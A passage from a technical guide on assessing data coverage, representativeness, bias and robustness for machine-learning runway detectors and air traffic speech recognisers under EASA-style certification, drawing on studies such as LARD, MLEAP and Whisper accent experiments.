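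Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. A test set may contain a low sun in haze, a low sun over a wet runway, and haze over a wet runway, but no image with all three. All three together could be the difficult case, because the wet surface reflects the sun while the haze hides the runway's edges. The eight parameters have 7,000 combinations of three values. Fifty images can cover at most 2,800 of them, and at most 50 of the 390,625 cells.

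Researchers at the German Aerospace Center aim to cover every relevant cell, or combination of parameter ranges, with data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes how they reduce the number of cells before counting the data in each. They first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. Then they work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They choose the bins last, making them narrower where a parameter has more effect on safety. The count shows which cells are empty, so the team can plan new scenarios or flights to fill them.

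One study's test case was VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe an encounter. The researchers divided the values of each into bins, which gave 55,296,000 cells, one for each combination of bins. They then used only one bin each for the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which reduced the total to 192,000 cells.

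Next they excluded encounters in which the aircraft could no longer come dangerously close. They counted a vertical separation of 100 feet as dangerous, and their own aircraft could climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. The largest separation that still matters therefore depends on the time left before the aircraft pass:

largest relevant separation = 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × time left, up to the ODD limit of 1,500 ft

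They also excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. These two rules reduced the count by another 60%, to 76,416 cells.

The existing data, 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, filled 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%). After the exclusions, they filled 2,001 of 76,416 (2.62%), so more than two thirds of the filled cells were ones the researchers had judged irrelevant. The researchers point out that nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the result still shows that a large data set can be far from complete.

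By far the largest reduction in the number of cells came from giving two variables a single bin each. For one of them, the other aircraft's vertical speed, this was justified only because that aircraft always flew level in the simulations. If it may climb or descend, the number of cells grows by a factor of up to 32. The first exclusion is hard to dispute because it rests on physics. The second exclusion is weaker because an aircraft that is moving away now can reverse its climb or descent in the time left. An assessor should therefore ask why each removal was made, as well as how much coverage remains.

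The method would need some changes for the runway detector because it works only for parameters that have an order, such as visibility or sun elevation. Categorical parameters, such as surface type (asphalt or concrete), need separate treatment. A cell counts as covered if it contains at least one data point. The researchers stress that this shows only that the network was run on data from that region. It may still have given the wrong answer there.

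Some coverage measures don't divide the ODD into cells. The same paper reviews several, including the convex hull, which misses gaps in the middle of the data. Another measure adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around every data point. The result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100% because the spheres overlap. Density estimates are more promising. They show how densely the data lie around each point of the ODD, so a team can find sparse regions, but someone still has to set the density below which a region counts as too sparse.

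### Testing representativeness

To test whether data follow the right distribution, a team first has to know that distribution. Stefani and colleagues recommend taking it from real operations if possible. Otherwise, they recommend a representative simulation, then an assumption based on physics, then expert opinion or existing standards. For the runway detector, flight records and an almanac would give the distribution of sun elevation, and airport weather archives would give the distribution of visibility. Measuring the distribution of camera blur would probably require test flights.

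EASA suggests goodness-of-fit tests for comparing the data with this target. The best known is the chi-squared test. It compares the number of images Oᵢ in each bin with the number expected, which is the total n multiplied by the target share pᵢ:

χ² = sum over all bins of (Oᵢ − n × pᵢ)² / (n × pᵢ)

If χ² exceeds a limit, the data probably do not follow the target. But χ² also grows with the amount of data. Suppose that 2% of real approaches have a low sun, and 2.2% of the images do. With 5,000 images, χ² is about 1.0, well below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 500,000 images and the same shares, it is about 102, so the data fail the test even though the difference hardly matters. Stefani and colleagues found the same problem with 1.97 million rows of collision-avoidance data, where the test rejected even a variable that matched its target almost perfectly.

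They therefore use two measures of how large the difference is. Cramér's V is the square root of χ²/n, which removes the effect of the data set's size. In the illustration it is 0.014 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the target share pᵢ of each bin with the observed share qᵢ:

D = sum over all bins of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Both measures are zero for a perfect match. EASA sets no limits for them, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own. They rate a V below 0.2 or a D below 0.15 as "good" or better, and also require at least one data point in every bin.

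Their results show that data can be nearly complete and still unrepresentative. For the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, the data covered 89.65% of the bins, but most encounters took place within 500 feet, while the target spread them over a much wider range. The divergence was 1.04, a clear fail, but Cramér's V was 0.17, which counts as good. The target was an expert's assumption, so a poor score could also mean that the assumption was wrong.

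The proposed limits are too generous for rare conditions. If the same illustrative set of 5,000 images had one low-sun image instead of 100, Cramér's V would be 0.14 and D would be 0.07. The data would count as good on both measures, and every bin would contain at least one image, even though the condition most likely to cause a failure was almost absent. The chi-squared test would have detected the shortfall, because χ² is about 100, so it may still be the better choice for sets of a few thousand images. Stefani and colleagues suggest stricter limits for parameters with more effect on safety, and their limits for an "excellent" match would also detect this shortfall.

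All these tests check one parameter at a time, so a data set can pass them with the right shares of hazy images and low-sun images but no hazy images with a low sun.

Parameters capture only part of what matters in images, so a team may want to compare the images themselves. In the 2020 report on their first joint project, EASA and Daedalean proposed doing this with a distribution discriminator, which tests whether a set of samples could have come from a given distribution. One way to build the discriminator is to train a second network to tell the test images from images recorded in operation. If this network does no better than guessing on images not used in its training, it has detected no difference between the two sets.

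With this method, nobody has to list the parameters in advance, but it needs operational images, which the maker of a new system may not have. A discriminator can also separate two sets of images by features that are irrelevant to the operating conditions. In LARD, the synthetic images carry a watermark that users have to crop away, and the runway in the real images tends to sit towards the bottom right because of where the cameras were in the cockpit. A discriminator could use either feature to separate the sets, and the result wouldn't show whether they differ in haze or sun. If it fails to separate them, it may just be too weak. The applicant would therefore have to justify the discriminator, itself a learned model, to support the perception model.

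Cappi and colleagues compared the training and test images using simpler features, including the runway's position in the picture and the shape and size of the box around it. They found that the distributions were similar, but that there were too few large runways seen from close up. The comparison is useful for finding such gaps, but it is weaker evidence that the data are representative, because they assumed that the test set represented the ODD, and most images in both sets came from the same image generator.

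### What the MLEAP project found

The MLEAP project ran from 2022 to 2024, before the German Aerospace Center's coverage methods appeared. Slides from its closing event, the MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Stakeholders Day Conference* (2024), report that the team found more than 80 methods of assessing data sets and selected about 20 to test. It tested them first on simple public data sets, then tried those that looked useful on aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft in photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

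Several methods gave suggestive results, but few gave conclusive ones. For the damage photographs, the team used principal component analysis to examine the effect of adding altered copies of existing images. This method reduces each image to a few numbers, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. The points became denser, which the team took as a gain in completeness, but they covered a smaller area, which it took as a loss in representativeness. The team also recorded which of the network's neurons responded to the images. Adding the copies did not change the pattern, so the team concluded that the network was not learning from them.

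The team used an open-source tool called Cleanlab to find problems with the same photographs. Of 3,659 training images of dents, it flagged 284 as blurry and 143 as near-duplicates. The set given to the tool had only 28 training images of lightning strikes, the other type of damage, and three test images, which are clearly too few.

Coverage was hardest to check for speech. The MLEAP team wanted to measure whether recordings covered the range of things that controllers say. It tried four ways of turning speech into numbers, but none captured meaning, so it could not compare recordings by what was said. A team building a radio speech recogniser can count the hours of each accent and type of noise, but the MLEAP team found no good way to check the content automatically.

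The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), lists more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. None of the tested methods could isolate even a few of them. Most of the methods were designed for other purposes, and their results had several possible explanations. For example, if one class of images is more varied than another, the data may be unbalanced, or the class may be more varied in reality. Only someone who knows the subject can tell which, so the consortium fell back on expert judgement.

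The methods published in 2026 are more precise, but they still depend on experts to choose the bins, the exclusions and the target distributions. Once experts have made these choices, the calculation is repeatable and an assessor can challenge each choice separately, which is an improvement over an expert's general statement that the data look sufficient. The German Aerospace Center has demonstrated the methods on a few numerical variables, but not on images.

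### Why the two properties conflict

A representative set may hold too few images of rare combinations of conditions to be complete. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of approaches have a low sun, 5% have haze and 10% have a wet runway, and that these conditions occur independently. All three then occur together in one approach out of 10,000. A representative set of 5,000 images would most likely contain no images of this combination, and collecting thirty would take about 300,000 images.

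For the second version of LARD, Bougacha and colleagues drew positions and attitudes evenly from the permitted ranges, with ten images per segment for each runway and image source. In the segment farthest from the runway, where the bank limit is 30°, an aircraft banking by 28° is therefore about as common as one banking by 2°, although most real approaches are probably much closer to level. This is a good way to reach the edges of the ODD, but a detector's average accuracy on such a set would not predict how often it fails in service.

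A team can get around part of the conflict by testing on a balanced set and weighting the results afterwards:

expected accuracy = sum over all cells of (share of the cell in operation × accuracy in the cell)

Weighting works only if the team knows how common each condition is and has enough images in every important cell, and the weights become wrong when those frequencies change. The team could also keep two test sets, a representative one for measuring the overall error rate and a balanced one for finding weak spots. EASA asks for each set to be both representative and balanced, so an applicant would need the authority's agreement to use either solution.

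The conflict also affects the order of the checks. Stefani and colleagues test representativeness first, because adding data to correct the distribution would change which combinations are present. But if a team then adds images to fill in missing combinations, the distribution shifts towards the rare conditions and may fail the first check. Without weights or separate sets, the team could have to repeat both checks several times.

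### How coverage can mislead

The cells describe the conditions under which images were taken, but the network's output can depend on anything in the image. A cell for clear air, a dry runway and a high sun may hold a thousand images, all from airports surrounded by grass. The network may then have learned to recognise a runway as a grey strip on green ground, and it could fail at a desert airport even though the coverage report shows no gap.

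As a partial remedy, Cappi and colleagues ask experts to sort the contents of the picture by how much a detector should rely on them. The runway's four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or a parallel taxiway may help, but the detector must also work without it. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. If analysis shows that the network uses the fields, the team has found a bias and should change the training. Cappi and colleagues also suggest listing features that rule out a runway, such as cars and a central barrier, because a motorway can look like a runway from a distance.

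Near-identical frames can make a cell look much fuller than it is. At 30 frames per second, ten seconds of one hazy landing produce 300 images, and most of them will fall into the same few cells. They share the same runway, weather and camera, so they are closer to one example than to 300. Cappi and colleagues warn that thousands of images per runway may be too similar to be independent, while a few dozen may not include the edge cases. Software may not detect the similarity, because two frames taken five seconds apart can differ in most of their pixels. Counting separate landings, runways and days in each cell is more informative. As a similar precaution, Christensen and colleagues merge recordings that are closer together than the measuring equipment can distinguish, so that repeated visits to one condition do not enlarge the ODD.

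A coverage figure also does not show whether a dataset includes data from outside the operating conditions. Cappi and colleagues found that the positions in LARD's training images spanned the whole approach cone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) later compared each of the 12,212 training images with the same ranges and found that only 7,868 (64%) lay inside them. The other images do not reduce coverage, but they can influence what the network learns, and Dario and colleagues removed them before training.

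They checked coverage only for the aircraft's position and attitude. Their ODD also required clear daylight and no bad weather, but the images came with no record of weather or lighting. A team cannot count the data in each cell of an ODD parameter if nobody recorded that parameter's values.

The hardest gaps to find are in parameters that nobody listed. Werner and colleagues follow the convention that a condition missing from the table has no effect on the system. They add that the developers must check this assumption, which is difficult for conditions nobody has thought of. The table for the runway detector, for example, includes the sun's elevation but not its direction. A low sun lights the runway well when it is behind the aircraft but shines into the camera when it is ahead. The team could reach full coverage by filling every low-sun cell with images from morning approaches towards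 the west, without ever testing the network against glare.

A trained network's failures can help expose such a gap, which is one reason the MLEAP Consortium judges data against the model as well as the ODD. If the detector fails on some low-sun images and not on others, an engineer who compares the two groups may notice that the sun's position differs between them.

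## Finding bias in the data and in the trained model

A team can search for bias in the data before training and in the model's errors afterwards. The data should come first because engineers measure errors against its labels, and a wrong label can make a correct detection look like a miss.

### Auditing the data

An audit can check for each cause of data bias that EASA lists: the original source, the sensor, reliance on a single source, sampling, cleaning and labelling. Existing runway data sets offer examples of each.

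Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023), in *LARD*, built the first version of the LARD data set with Google Earth Studio, which renders views of the ground from satellite imagery. Its training set has 14,433 synthetic images of 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images from 40 other airports and 103 frames from videos of real landings. People labelled the real frames by hand. For the synthetic images, they marked each runway's corners once, as geographic coordinates, and software calculated where they appeared in every image.

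Calculating image labels from runway coordinates saves a lot of work, but one wrong coordinate shifts the label in all of the roughly 450 training images of that runway. Random labelling mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas a consistent shift teaches the network to put the corner in the wrong place. When Bougacha and colleagues built LARD 2.0, they found that a public database of runway corners was typically wrong by a few metres. They rendered each runway end from directly above, trained a detector to find its corners, and calculated new coordinates for each image source. An auditor can check for such shifts by relabelling a sample by hand and averaging the differences from the original labels. If the average is clearly different from zero, the labels are biased.

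To find sensor errors, the team compares the development camera with the one on the aircraft. LARD's synthetic images are nearly square, while most of its real frames are widescreen and come from cameras in the cockpit. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that relying on Google Earth alone may also introduce biases, because the tool adapts satellite images to a chosen time of day by a method Google does not disclose.

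A large set of images can still be a biased sample. For *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) had real photographs from 27 airports, all in the United States. Photographs of the same airport were so alike that the researchers used only 1,000 of the real images for training. A team that wants to use such a detector in Europe or Africa should count airports and countries as well as images.

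Cleaning a dataset can remove the cases a detector most needs. For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues started with the 300 busiest airports and dropped 40 because the imagery was poor. They planned about 147,000 images (30 from each of five sources for each of about 980 runways), but only about 110,000 passed quality control. Some rejected images lacked runway markings, and others placed the camera inside a hillside. These were good reasons to reject them, but mountain airports probably lost more images than airports on plains. A team should therefore record what it removes and why, and compare removal rates between slices.

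Labels can be wrong more often in one condition than in others. Software labelled Chigot and colleagues' real images from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, so a label could mark a runway hidden by cloud. In testing, failing to detect that runway would count as a miss, and the model's performance in cloud would look worse than it is. The team should check by hand both the apparent errors in a subset where the model performs poorly and a random sample of the apparent successes, since a bad label can also hide a real error.

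### Comparing slices

Before counting misses, the team has to decide when a detection is correct. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, describe the usual rule, which compares the box predicted by the detector with the labelled one:

intersection over union (IoU) = area shared by both boxes / total area covered by the two boxes

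A detection is correct if its IoU exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. Recall is the share of real runways that the detector finds, so the miss rate is 1 minus recall. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over different levels of recall, giving a score from 0 to 1. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the stricter AP50:95 averages AP over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

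A detection can have a high IoU and still be unusable, because the next stage of a landing system looks for runway corners only inside the box, and its position estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three are visible. Zouzou and colleagues therefore also require the box to contain the whole runway. A comparison between slices should use this stricter rule, because a detector might cut off corners more often on wide runways than on narrow ones.

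Average precision (AP) is useful for comparing models but less useful for comparing slices of the data, because it averages over many confidence thresholds and the aircraft will use only one. At that threshold, the team should compare the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. For a traffic detector, the team can sort misses by the type and apparent size of the other aircraft. False alarms don't correspond to a real aircraft, so the team should count them per hour of flight for each background and type of light.

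A gap between two slices may have a different cause from the one in their names. In this illustrative example, a traffic detector misses 25% of gliders and 10% of powered aircraft:

| Background | Gliders missed | Powered aircraft missed |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Ground | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All images | 25 of 100 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

The detector does equally well on gliders and other aircraft when the background is the same. Gliders only seem harder to detect because most of those pictured were flying low, in front of fields and woods. More pictures of any aircraft against the ground might therefore improve detection, but more pictures of gliders against the sky would not.

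*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing groups with all other recorded conditions held equal, and suggests a check for unrecorded causes. Voices change little in middle age, so if a recogniser does much better on one middle-aged group than on another, the difference probably comes from the test. A team working on runway perception could similarly compare a model's results on images taken on odd and even dates. A large gap would suggest that the two sets of images differ in something the team has not recorded.

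### From unseen airports to real images

Runway detectors can do well at new airports when the test images come from the same sources as the training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on half of LARD 2.0's airports and tested them on the other half. One detector reached an AP50 of 0.967 on runways within the operational design domain (ODD) at the test airports. At a stricter IoU threshold of 0.75, its score fell to 0.812, so it usually found the runway but didn't always place the box precisely. All the test images were synthetic, so these scores don't measure how well it would do with a real camera.

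*YOLO-RWY* (2024) presents a detector trained only on LARD's synthetic images and tested on real ones. Chigot and colleagues compared training on real images, on images from the flight simulator X-Plane, and on a mixture of the two. They tested on 200 real daytime images from eight airports that were not in any training set. The table gives AP50:95 from both studies as percentages.

| Study | Training images | Test images | AP50:95 |
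|---|---|---|---|
| *YOLO-RWY* | Synthetic | Synthetic | 76.0 |
| | Synthetic | Real, normal conditions | 61.1 |
| | Synthetic | Real, edge cases | 41.3 |
| | Synthetic, then some real | Real, edge cases | 57.9 |
| Chigot and colleagues | 1,000 real | Real, by day | 58.6 |
| | 10,000 synthetic | Real, by day | 59.0 |
| | Both | Real, by day | 65.3 |

The YOLO-RWY detector scored about 15 points lower on real images than on synthetic ones, and another 20 points lower on the edge cases. Some of its errors on real images came from lost detail. Doubling the width and height of the input image from 640 to 1,280 pixels raised its score on all the real images from 57.8 to 70.7, but slowed it from 154 to 46 images per second.

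Chigot and colleagues' results do not show that a synthetic image is as good as a real one. The synthetic set was ten times larger and covered 199 airports instead of 19, and the network had already learned from ordinary photographs before it was trained on either set. The 0.4-point difference between real and synthetic training is far too small to matter on images from eight airports. The gain from training on real and synthetic images together is more convincing.

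The gap between detectors trained on synthetic images and those trained on real ones depends heavily on the test set. *Drone Detection using Deep Neural Networks Trained on Pure Synthetic Data* (2024) compares a synthetic-trained detector with similar detectors trained on real images. The synthetic-trained detector was less than 1 point behind in AP50 on one set of real images, 13 points behind on another and 30 points behind on the third, where it scored 67.8%. On that third set, a detector trained on real images from a different collection scored only 54.2%. Real training images from a different collection can therefore be worse than synthetic ones, and a team cannot assume that a gap measured on one set of images will apply to its own aircraft.

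### Looking for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that appears alongside the target in the training data but is not part of the target, such as the grass beside a runway. Analysing the training errors, as EASA suggests, will not reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on one still gets the right answer on the training images where the two appear together. The team has to test the model on images where one appears without the other.

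Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven detectors on different combinations of image sources. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. They concluded that it had overfitted to that simulator's runway models and textures. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score. An applicant with only X-Plane images would have got good results at airports that were not in the training data, and would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

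When no such comparison is available, explanation methods can suggest what a network relies on. Gradient-based methods calculate how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the output and display this as a heat map. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the detector's confidence falls. LIME hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the results. Researchers have applied a method called BE-LIME to runway detectors trained on LARD.

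Heat maps are good at exposing crude shortcuts, such as a network's reliance on a watermark or a control tower. They are less reliable when the shortcut lies on or next to the target. A bright runway edge may mean that the network uses the painted line, or that it uses the contrast between asphalt and grass. Covering part of an image also produces a picture unlike any the network has seen, so its confidence may fall because of the grey patch itself. Some heat maps hardly change when an engineer replaces the network's weights with random numbers, so they reflect the image more than what the network has learned. An applicant should test for this before using a map as evidence.

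An explanation should be treated as a hypothesis and tested by changing only the suspected feature. If the map highlights the grass, the team can replace the grass with sand and see whether the predicted runway corners move. LARD 2.0 makes a broader version of this test fairly easy, because its scenario files can be used to render the same approach in all five sources. The textures and lighting change while the aircraft's position stays the same, apart from small offsets between sources.

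### Accents in air traffic control speech

For a radio speech recogniser, the slices are groups of speakers. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It can exceed 100% if the recogniser adds many words.

Researchers found that speech recognition errors differed between groups of speakers well before current models. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (2018) reports almost twice the word error rate for pilots as for controllers. French-accented English was the most common accent in the recordings. Most controllers were native French speakers, while the pilots' accents were more varied. This difference in accents may explain the gap, although pilots also speak from noisy cockpits.

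Wee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications*, studied accents more directly for Singapore's air force. They tuned versions of Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recogniser, on 37 hours of radio speech with Southeast Asian accents. They compared these with versions that another project had tuned on ATCO2, a collection of air traffic recordings with weaker accents. They also tested on ATCOSIM, which contains simulated traffic with German, Swiss and French accents.

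| Recogniser | Error rate on ATCO2 | On ATCOSIM | On Southeast Asian speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Small, not tuned | 96.4% | 91.1% | 122.6% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on ATCO2 | 42.5% | 54.3% | 70.4% |
| Whisper Small, tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 57.4% | 51.1% | 9.8% |
| Whisper Large v3, tuned on ATCO2 | 37.6% | 46.3% | 55.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 Turbo, tuned on Southeast Asian speech | 51.5% | 41.1% | 11.8% |

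The MLEAP Consortium aimed for a word error rate of 10% in air traffic speech, regardless of accent, noise or speaking rate. The small recogniser tuned on Southeast Asian speech just meets this target on similar recordings. Its error rate is more than five times as high on the other two sets, so a crew flying from Singapore to Frankfurt could not rely on it for the whole trip.

Accent may account for only part of this difference. The recordings also differ in noise and in the names of local waypoints, which a recogniser can learn as vocabulary. Wee and colleagues used software to reduce the noise in their data, which may have made those recordings easier to recognise. They divided the data into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. If the same controllers speak in all three parts, the 9.8% is partly due to the recogniser having been trained on their voices.

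Speaking rate is another possible cause of a gap between groups. *How Does Pre-trained Wav2Vec 2.0 Perform on Domain Shifted ASR?* (2022) compares male and female speakers in ATCOSIM, where the women spoke 3.4 words per second on average and the men 2.9. It says the recogniser might have a small gender bias, but recommends more thorough experiments before drawing firm conclusions.

To isolate the effect of accent, a team would need speakers with different accents to read the same clearances over the same radio channel. Herron and colleagues point out that this test can miss differences that matter in real use, where groups may also differ in their wording and background noise. An applicant therefore needs recordings from actual operations to measure the risk, as well as these matched recordings to find its cause.

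### Small slices and false discoveries

Dividing the results into finer slices makes hidden failures easier to isolate, but it leaves fewer images in each slice. Suppose a runway detector makes no mistakes on 20 independent images of hazy approaches. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of seeing no misses is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

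(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The detector could therefore still miss about 14% of runways in haze. To bring that limit down to 5%, the team needs 59 independent images without a miss, and for 1% it needs 299. If the 20 images came from only four landings, and the detector tended to succeed or fail on a whole landing, the team would in effect have only four results, and the limit would be about 53%.

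Speech has the same problem, because a thousand sentences from one controller still represent one voice. Herron and colleagues recommend averaging the errors for each speaker first and then averaging over the speakers. They estimate the number of speakers n needed in each group as follows:

n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the team wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the error rate between speakers. The two z values depend on the accepted risks of a false alarm and of missing a real gap. For a gap of 10 percentage points, a σ of 15 points, 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the team calculates about 35 speakers per group. That is correct for a two-sided test, but the one-sided test they describe would need about 28. For a gap of 5 points, either number quadruples. Recording more sentences from each speaker helps only a little, because it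 does not reduce the differences between speakers.

Testing many slices also turns up gaps that are due to chance. If a team compares 40 slices with the rest of the data and accepts a 5% risk of finding a false gap each time, it should expect two false gaps even if the detector performs equally well on every slice. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap counts only if its p-value is below 0.00125. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if there is no real difference.

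Bonferroni's correction makes false discoveries rare, but it misses many real weaknesses in small slices. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false discoveries among the reported gaps. The team chooses the share q it will accept, such as 10%, and sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest. It then finds the last p-value that is no greater than its rank times q/m, and reports that gap and all those ranked before it. For example, suppose the team tests 40 slices with q at 10%, the four smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.003, 0.006 and 0.02, and all the others are above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so the team reports three gaps, whereas Bonferroni's correction would leave only one.

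In a safety case, overlooking a real weakness is usually worse than investigating a false one. It therefore makes sense to flag suspicious slices with a loose threshold and then confirm them on new data. Slices that engineers have a physical reason to worry about, such as low sun ahead, should be on the list from the start and get enough images of their own. A slice does not pass just because it shows no significant gap. The team should still report the highest miss rate compatible with the slice's results, which may be far too high to accept.

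### Repairs and what they cost

If the weak slice had too few examples, the most direct remedy is to add new data. Synthetic images are quick to produce once the tools exist. Bougacha and colleagues needed 15 to 40 hours to render the images from each source and a few minutes to label them. Chigot and colleagues had no real night images for training, but adding synthetic ones to the real daytime set raised the AP on real night images from about 15 to 43. That was still far below the daytime score, so a team that adds synthetic images may also need real flights in those conditions.

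Adding training data for some cases can also make a model worse on others. The first LARD 2.0 detector found only 57% of the runways just outside the ODD limits. When Bougacha and colleagues included such runways as targets in training, it found 95%, but the AP50 within the ODD fell from 0.967 to 0.870 because detections beyond the limits now counted as false alarms. Wee and colleagues report that further training an earlier Airbus speech recogniser on Chinese-accented speech increased its errors on accents it had already learned.

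Reweighting makes existing examples from the weak slice count more in training. It takes almost no extra work, but it also amplifies any mistakes in those examples. If 2% of the images have a low sun and the team wants them to carry 20% of the total weight, each must count about twelve times as much as an ordinary image. A wrong label on one of them then also counts about twelve times as much, and the network may memorise the few low-sun runways in the training set.

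The best balance of training data is hard to predict. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) reports that a small Whisper model had a word error rate of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. Further training on different mixtures of speakers reduced this gap by up to 97%. The best result came from a mixture with 60% women, but the gap did not change steadily with the mixture. When Chigot and colleagues gave real and synthetic images equal shares in each training step, the AP was 64.0, slightly lower than the 65.3 from simply mixing them.

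A larger model does not remove the need for these repairs. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares three sizes of Whisper on general speech, using the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's. This ratio fell from 4.0 in the smallest model to 3.1 in the largest for ethnic groups, but rose from 3.2 to 5.3 for accents. The largest model had begun to add words when transcribing Indian-accented speech. After any change to the model, the team should therefore retest every slice, including those that were fine before.

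If neither data nor weighting helps, the applicant can narrow the ODD. The operator may then be unable to use the detector on winter afternoons or at desert airports. The crew or the system must also be able to tell when the restriction applies. This is easy for low sun, which software can calculate from the time, position and runway direction, and for airports, which the applicant can list. It is much harder for haze if the aircraft has no instrument to measure it. Narrowing the ODD hardly works for accents, because a pilot cannot choose which controller will answer.

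Whichever remedy the team chooses, it cannot show that the remedy worked by using the same test images that guided it. Suppose a team retrains its runway detector 20 times and tests each version on the same 50 low-sun images, and every version has a true miss rate of 10% in low sun. If the versions' errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one version will miss no more than two of the 50 runways, an apparent miss rate of 4% or less. The team would probably select that version and report an improvement that does not exist. In practice, the versions would share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but the selection would still favour the version that happened to suit those images.

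The replacement test set has to contain new landings, and preferably new airports. If the sun is low in 2% of approaches, collecting 299 independent examples from ordinary traffic would take about 15,000 landings. Scheduling flights around sunrise and sunset would take far fewer. The team can also avoid using up test sets by looking for weak slices in the validation data and leaving the test set unopened until the repairs are finished.

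## Testing for brittleness

Comparing subsets of ordinary test data shows where a model already fails. To learn how close it is to failing elsewhere, engineers can alter recorded images, search a simulator for conditions in which the system fails, or construct inputs intended to make the model fail. They can also prove mathematically that no input in a given set pushes the output past a limit. A proof supports the strongest claim, but for neural networks that process camera images it usually covers a very small set of images.

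The MLEAP Consortium distinguishes disturbances to images at five levels: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. For a runway detector, examples would be sensor noise (pixel), snow cover (domain), unusual runway markings (object), a lorry on the runway (scene) and a shadow that moves across the runway during the approach (scenario). The consortium also notes that other documents, such as ISO/IEC standards, may define "robustness" differently from EASA. An applicant who calls a model robust should therefore list the disturbances it withstood.

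### Perturbation tests

In a perturbation test, engineers add noise, blur, brightness changes, obstructions or lens dirt to recorded images and run the model on them again. Each labelled image can yield dozens of test cases, because its label stays valid as long as the change does not move the runway in the picture.

Choosing how severe the disturbances should be is harder. The numbered levels that general-purpose tools often offer, such as "level 3 blur", have no particular relation to an aircraft's camera, so the applicant should measure the disturbances on the real equipment. To measure noise, engineers can photograph a fixed scene a hundred times and calculate how much each pixel varies. They can measure blur in vibration tests, and the size and position of dirt by inspecting the camera window after flights. The tests should run from zero disturbance to slightly beyond the ODD limit,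 to show whether performance declines gradually or collapses just past the limit.

The team also has to apply the disturbance at the right stage. Suppose a camera records images 2,048 pixels wide and the software shrinks them to 512. Two pixels of blur in the camera image become half a pixel in the network's input, so a team that blurs the small image by two pixels applies four times as much blur as it should. Similarly, subtracting the same amount from every pixel imitates dusk poorly, because low light weakens the signal while much of the sensor noise remains.

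A disturbance of the same severity can affect one task far more than another. Two pixels of blur hardly affect a runway 200 pixels wide, but they can erase a distant aircraft that covers four pixels. For a radio speech recogniser, the equivalent disturbances are cockpit noise, fading and a clipped first syllable. Engineers can express the noise level as a speech-to-noise ratio in decibels.

Tests for dirt on the sensor window need to cover whole approaches rather than single frames. Sensor noise changes with every frame, so the smoothing filter after the network removes much of its effect. But a dead insect stays in one place on the window and may hide the same runway corner in frame after frame.

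The basic measures are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at each severity, but these rates don't show changes that cancel out. Suppose a detector finds the runway in 960 of 1,000 test images without blur and in 955 with blur. The detection rate falls by only half a percentage point even if 35 detections disappeared and 30 new ones appeared, which would mean the blur changed the result on 65 images. In flight, the pilot might see such changes as flickering guidance. The team should therefore also report how many results changed and, for runway corners, how far the corners moved, including the largest movement.

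In *Verification for Object Detection* (2024), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA use a stricter measure for runway detection. For each image, they take the lowest overlap (IoU) between the predicted and correct boxes that any disturbance within the chosen range can cause, and compare it with a threshold. They do not specify the threshold or the distance from which a detector should be stable. An applicant has to set both according to the needs of the landing system.

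Under severe disturbances, the system may be right to give no output. For example, it should probably disable its output if dirt hides half the runway. The test should therefore count missing outputs separately from wrong ones.

A perturbation test covers only the disturbances, severities and combinations that the testers chose. Five levels each of noise, blur and brightness already give 125 combinations per image. Simulated dirt may also differ from real dirt. For example, a water droplet bends light as well as blocking it. The team should therefore repeat part of the test with a dirty window.

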